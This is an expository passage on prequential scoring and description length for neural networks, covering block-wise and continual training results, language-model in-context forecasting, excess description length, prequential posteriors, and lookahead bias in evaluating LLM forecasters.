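In block-wise scoring, the analyst trains a network on the first *t*₁ cases and uses it to forecast every case up to *t*₂. The analyst then trains a new network on the first *t*₂ cases, and so on. The first block has no trained network, so each of the *K* classes gets the same probability. With inputs *x*, labels *y* and log loss, the total is

$$S^{\text{block}} = t_1\ln K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\;\sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \hat\theta_{t_s}),$$

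where the weights $\hat\theta_{t_s}$ come from the first *tₛ* cases and the last block ends at *n*. If the first block has 1,000 pictures and the training set doubles each time, CIFAR-10 needs only six training runs.

Most forecasts in a block come from a network that has seen less data than it could have, so the total is usually too high. In the earlier normal example, a plug-in forecaster that stops learning at observation *t* loses an extra 1/(2*t*) nats on each of the next *t* observations, or 0.50 in all. If it kept learning, it would lose about ½ ln 2, or 0.35. Doubling blocks therefore raise this extra loss by 44 percent. Blocks that grow by 10 percent raise it by only 5 percent, but CIFAR-10 would then need about 41 training runs. Neural networks have different learning curves, but the total is still biased upward whenever more data improve the forecasts. The bias is largest for models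 with a lot to learn, so it can change how models rank.

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used block-wise scores to measure how well deep networks compress labels. The best network encoded all the CIFAR-10 labels in 45,300 bits in total, compared with 166,000 for equal probabilities. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the best network needed 4,100 bits, compared with 199,000 for equal probabilities. The usual penalty of half the logarithm of the sample size per parameter would be 7.8 million bits for a million weights and 50,000 labels. That formula assumes that the data determine every parameter, which isn't true of these networks.

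An approximate Bayesian method, which chose a distribution over the weights to minimise a bound on the description length, did much worse, with 89,000 bits on CIFAR-10 and 22,200 on MNIST. Blier and Ollivier also observed the catch-up phenomenon. One network's forecasts on CIFAR-10 were better than equal probabilities after 1,000 pictures, but its total score wasn't better until 5,000.

### Training the same network throughout

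In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) tested continued training as an alternative. The network forecasts a small batch of new cases, and the program adds up the losses. The program then adjusts a single number that controls how confident the forecasts are, trains the network on the batch, and trains it again on a sample of older cases. Replaying old cases helps keep the network from forgetting them. To avoid holding all the data in memory, the program reads the file from several places at once and occasionally restarts each read from the beginning.

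Each method had 250 experiments with randomly chosen settings, or 100 on ImageNet, a much larger picture collection. Continued training gave the lowest totals for most computing budgets. The table compares the best totals from these experiments with earlier block-wise totals, in nats.

| Data | Earlier block-wise total | Continued training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,800 | 2,100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 31,400 | 22,100 |
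| ImageNet, same type of network | 3.32 million | 2.21 million |

Not all of this gain comes from continued training. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, continued training without the other refinements scored 32,400, slightly worse than the earlier block-wise total. Changing how the network scales its weights lowered the score to 26,400.

CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, was the exception to the overall result. With a large computing budget, retraining from scratch did better there, probably because a network that starts from old weights can generalise worse than a fresh one. On ordinary test pictures, the continually trained network had an error rate of 32.0 percent, compared with 28.1 percent for the same type of network trained in the usual way. The training method can therefore make a sequential total too high, even without blocks.

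Another of their experiments is a good argument for counting early losses. They overlaid three handwritten digits in red, green and blue, and labelled each picture by its red digit. After training on 100,000 pictures, networks that saw one, two or all three colours did about equally well on new pictures. But the red-only network's total sequential loss was about 300 nats lower, mostly because the others had to learn to ignore the irrelevant digits during the first 2,000 pictures. The sequential total is therefore much more informative than performance on new pictures about which colour determines the label, though any of the three networks would do for someone who only wants accurate labels.

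### Language models that learn from a few examples

A language model is a neural network that forecasts the next piece of a text. It can learn from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, so scoring its forecasts one at a time requires no retraining. In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) gave random sequences of 0s and 1s to two versions of the model Qwen2.5 and compared their forecasts with a Bayesian's. After 256 symbols, the smaller model lost 0.020 bits more than the Bayesian on the next symbol and the larger one 0.011 bits more, after the researchers mixed 1 percent of a uniform forecast into the models' forecasts. These differences are small, but they are larger than the 0.003 bits or so that a Bayesian loses at that point by not knowing the true probability.

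Unlike a Bayesian's, the models' forecasts also changed when the same examples came in a different order. Averaging the forecasts over several orders reduces the expected log loss. If one order gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.8, their average loss is 0.458 nats, while the averaged forecast of 0.65 has a loss of 0.431.

With more examples, it is often worth fine-tuning the model, which means training its weights further on the task. The result depends on settings such as the size of each training step, and a user with 100 examples can hardly set many aside for choosing these settings. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, proposed choosing them by sequential score. One pass through the examples with a given setting produces both a score and a trained model, and uses every example for both testing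 and training.

They tried this with Google's Gemma-2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks, keeping 100 examples per task for a final test and leaving about 150 for training. The search covered three step sizes and five amounts of training. The combined method also put earlier examples in the model's prompt, both in training and when answering. The table gives the 9-billion-parameter model's average test accuracy, with a margin of about two percentage points.

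| Method | Choice of settings and training | 30 examples | About 150 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Sequential score for each task | 52.8% | 69.7% |
| Fine-tuning | One setting for all tasks, sequential training | 49.8% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning | One setting for all tasks, ordinary training | 53.2% | 68.1% |
| Combined | Sequential score for each task | 68.8% | 78.7% |
| Combined | One setting for all tasks, sequential training | 69.1% | 77.7% |
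| Combined | One setting for all tasks, ordinary training | 68.9% | 78.7% |

For plain fine-tuning with 150 examples, choosing by sequential score gained 9.5 points over a single setting with the same kind of training. The gain is impressive because the researchers picked the single setting by its test accuracy, which a real user couldn't do. The choice hardly mattered for the combined method. The comparison doesn't include cross-validation, so the main reason to prefer sequential scores to it is that cross-validation would take more computation, repeating the fine-tuning for every split.

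### How much did the network learn?

A forecaster's total loss includes both the cost of learning and the unpredictability that remains afterward. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, separate the two because they want to know whether fine-tuning teaches a language model a new skill or brings out one it already had. Their measure is

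$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\ln p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta_{i-1}) \;-\; n\,L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*),$$

where θ*ᵢ*₋₁ are the weights before training on case *i*, θ* are the final weights, and *L*ₜₑₛₜ is the final model's average loss on new cases. Comparing with new cases avoids rewarding a model for memorising the old ones.

On the eight coin tosses, Laplace's rule lost 5.529 nats and ended with a forecast of 0.7 for heads. If the coin's true probability of heads is 3/4, that forecast loses an average of 0.568 nats per new toss, or 4.548 on eight, so the excess description length is 0.98 nats. If the coin is fair, the final forecast loses an average of 6.243 nats on eight new tosses, and the excess is −0.71 because the forecaster has learned a false bias from an unlucky sample. Donoway and colleagues prove that the expected excess can't be negative if no training step is expected to make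 forecasts of new cases worse.

One of their worked cases has 1,000 examples with random labels, drawn from four equally likely options. A model that keeps forecasting 25 percent for each label loses 1,386 nats in training and would lose the same on 1,000 new examples, so the excess is zero, as it should be when there is nothing to learn. They argue that this also holds for a model that memorises the labels, but that seems too strong, because memorising can make a model overconfident on new examples, which would push its test loss above the random level and the excess below zero.

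Blier and Ollivier had suggested a similar subtraction, using the final network's loss on the old data. They reasoned that the receiver ends up with the trained network too, as in Rissanen's predictive code, so the total must somehow contain a description of it. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this precise by proving that the extra loss from learning is an upper bound on the length of a description of the trained weights. That length depends on the training algorithm, because the code gives short descriptions to weights that the algorithm is likely to produce.

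The sequential estimate is an upper bound and can be far too high. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared it with a code that describes the trained model directly, and found that the sequential estimate was typically several times larger. The two ranked data sets similarly, but the direct code took two to ten times as long to compute. Sequential estimates are therefore more useful for comparing data sets than for stating how many bits a network contains.

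Descriptions of this kind can also help predict what a network will learn. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) that networks prefer a simple rule until there are enough data for a complicated one to save more bits on the labels than it adds in description. If the complicated rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per label, the network should switch at 10,000 examples. In experiments with coloured digits, where colour was a simple but unreliable shortcut, the networks changed rules in the order this theory predicts.

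### Weighting networks by their past forecasts

The methods so far train one network at a time. A Bayesian forecaster would average over many, but this requires a likelihood, and many forecasting networks don't have a computable one. These networks turn recent data and random noise into a simulated next value. Running one repeatedly gives a sample of possible outcomes, but not the density needed to compute the log loss.

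*Prequential posteriors* replaces the likelihood with a cumulative score that the analyst can estimate from such samples. Each set of weights θ gets

$$\pi(\theta \mid x_{1:n}) \propto \pi(\theta)\,e^{-\gamma S^n(\theta)},$$

where π(θ) is the prior and *Sⁿ*(θ) is the cumulative score of the network with those weights. As before, γ sets how much the data count relative to the prior, and log loss with γ = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. The networks in the experiments use the energy score instead:

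$$S_E(P, y) = 2\,E\lVert X - y\rVert - E\lVert X - X'\rVert,$$

where *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecast. For a single quantity, this is twice the continuous ranked probability score. If a network simulates temperatures of 14, 16 and 18 °C, the estimated score is 0.67 when the outcome is 17 °C and 15.33 when it is 25 °C.

As with Frazier and Poskitt's test, the result depends on the units. With equal priors and γ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a network whose total is 2 degrees lower than another's gets 7.4 times the weight. If the totals were in tenths of a degree, the same difference would be 20 and the ratio would be 485 million. The spread of the weights is therefore partly a matter of convention.

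In the first of three experiments, the model was a correct autoregression on the last five values, and its forecast errors fell as the data accumulated. The second used Lorenz 96, a set of equations that imitates the atmosphere with slow and fast variables. A network with 4,442 weights received only the slow variables and was updated after every 100 observations. Its forecasts were at first worse than those of an ensemble Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking such systems, but eventually became better. The filter was fairly easy to beat because it used simplified equations without the fast variables and couldn't learn what was missing. The third experiment forecast a pressure-related map of Europe one day ahead. The model was trained in yearly steps on data from 1979 to 1998 and tested on data from 1999 to 2002. Its forecasts kept improving, but the experiment included no other method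 to compare them with.

### Forecasting events the model has already read about

A sequential total leaves out the length of the forecaster's description. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) recommends counting this length when the learners are very different, since a program can score well by having details of the data built into it. Language models are an extreme case because their training text may include the outcomes of events that a researcher later asks them to "forecast".

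Such a forecast isn't prequential, even if the researcher shows the model only old news. The record of forecasts and outcomes can't reveal the problem, because a remembered outcome looks the same as a well-predicted one. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) explains how this happens with company news. The training text often contains both an announcement and later articles on how the share price reacted, so the model learns the two together. To measure the risk, the researchers ask the model to recall past outcomes and allow it to answer "unknown". A confident answer suggests that the model remembers the outcome, but an answer of "unknown" doesn't rule out bias, since a later article might influence a forecast even if the model can't recall it on request.

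*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect using families of models whose training data end in successive years. In the clean test, each model scores only headlines from the year after its training data end. In the contaminated test, the latest model scores headlines from all years. The table shows the returns on trades based on these scores, in hundredths of a percent, and their Sharpe ratios (return divided by its variability).

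| Model | Return, clean | Return, contaminated | Sharpe, clean | Sharpe, contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

Contamination raised returns by 10, 17 and 64 percent. The first two models kept most of their performance in the clean test, so memory can't explain all of their returns. Some of the difference may not be due to memory, because the latest model also learned how markets work from more recent text.

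Most researchers use commercial models and can't train a new one for each year. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) describes several checks for this situation. One compares GPT-4o with the older GPT-3.5, whose training data end earlier. If GPT-4o forecasts better only for events after GPT-3.5's cut-off, it may be recalling those events from its training data. Another check builds a portfolio from the model's stated recollections of currency returns, then tests whether the model's forecasts add anything to that portfolio.

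Even if a model has not memorised the outcomes, the test can still leak information from after the forecast date. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models that trade, lists shuffled cross-validation and moving averages centred on the current day among the common leaks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) found search engines returning pages from after the date limit because the pages carried the wrong date.

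The choice of questions can leak information too. Suppose 20 of 100 small companies close during a year, and a researcher writes questions about them from articles published afterward. Closed companies get less coverage, so the questions might cover 75 survivors and only 5 closures. A forecaster who gave every company its correct 80 percent chance of survival would have an average Brier score of 0.078 on these questions. A forecaster who guessed how the researcher picked the questions and gave every company 94 percent would get a better score, 0.059. Calibration tests avoid this problem by requiring the judge to choose which days to score before seeing their outcomes, and the same rule should apply to questions.

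*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes live testing as ideal. Evaluators ask models about future events, store the answers, and score them as the events unfold. The models can't have seen the outcomes, but the test takes time and many questions. If two models differ by 0.01 in average Brier score and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.2, the expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 1,600 independent questions. Questions about the same election or the same month's markets aren't independent, so the real number is higher. By the time the outcomes are known, the developer may have replaced both models. Questions that resolve within days shorten the wait, but the model that forecasts best a week ahead may not forecast best a year ahead.
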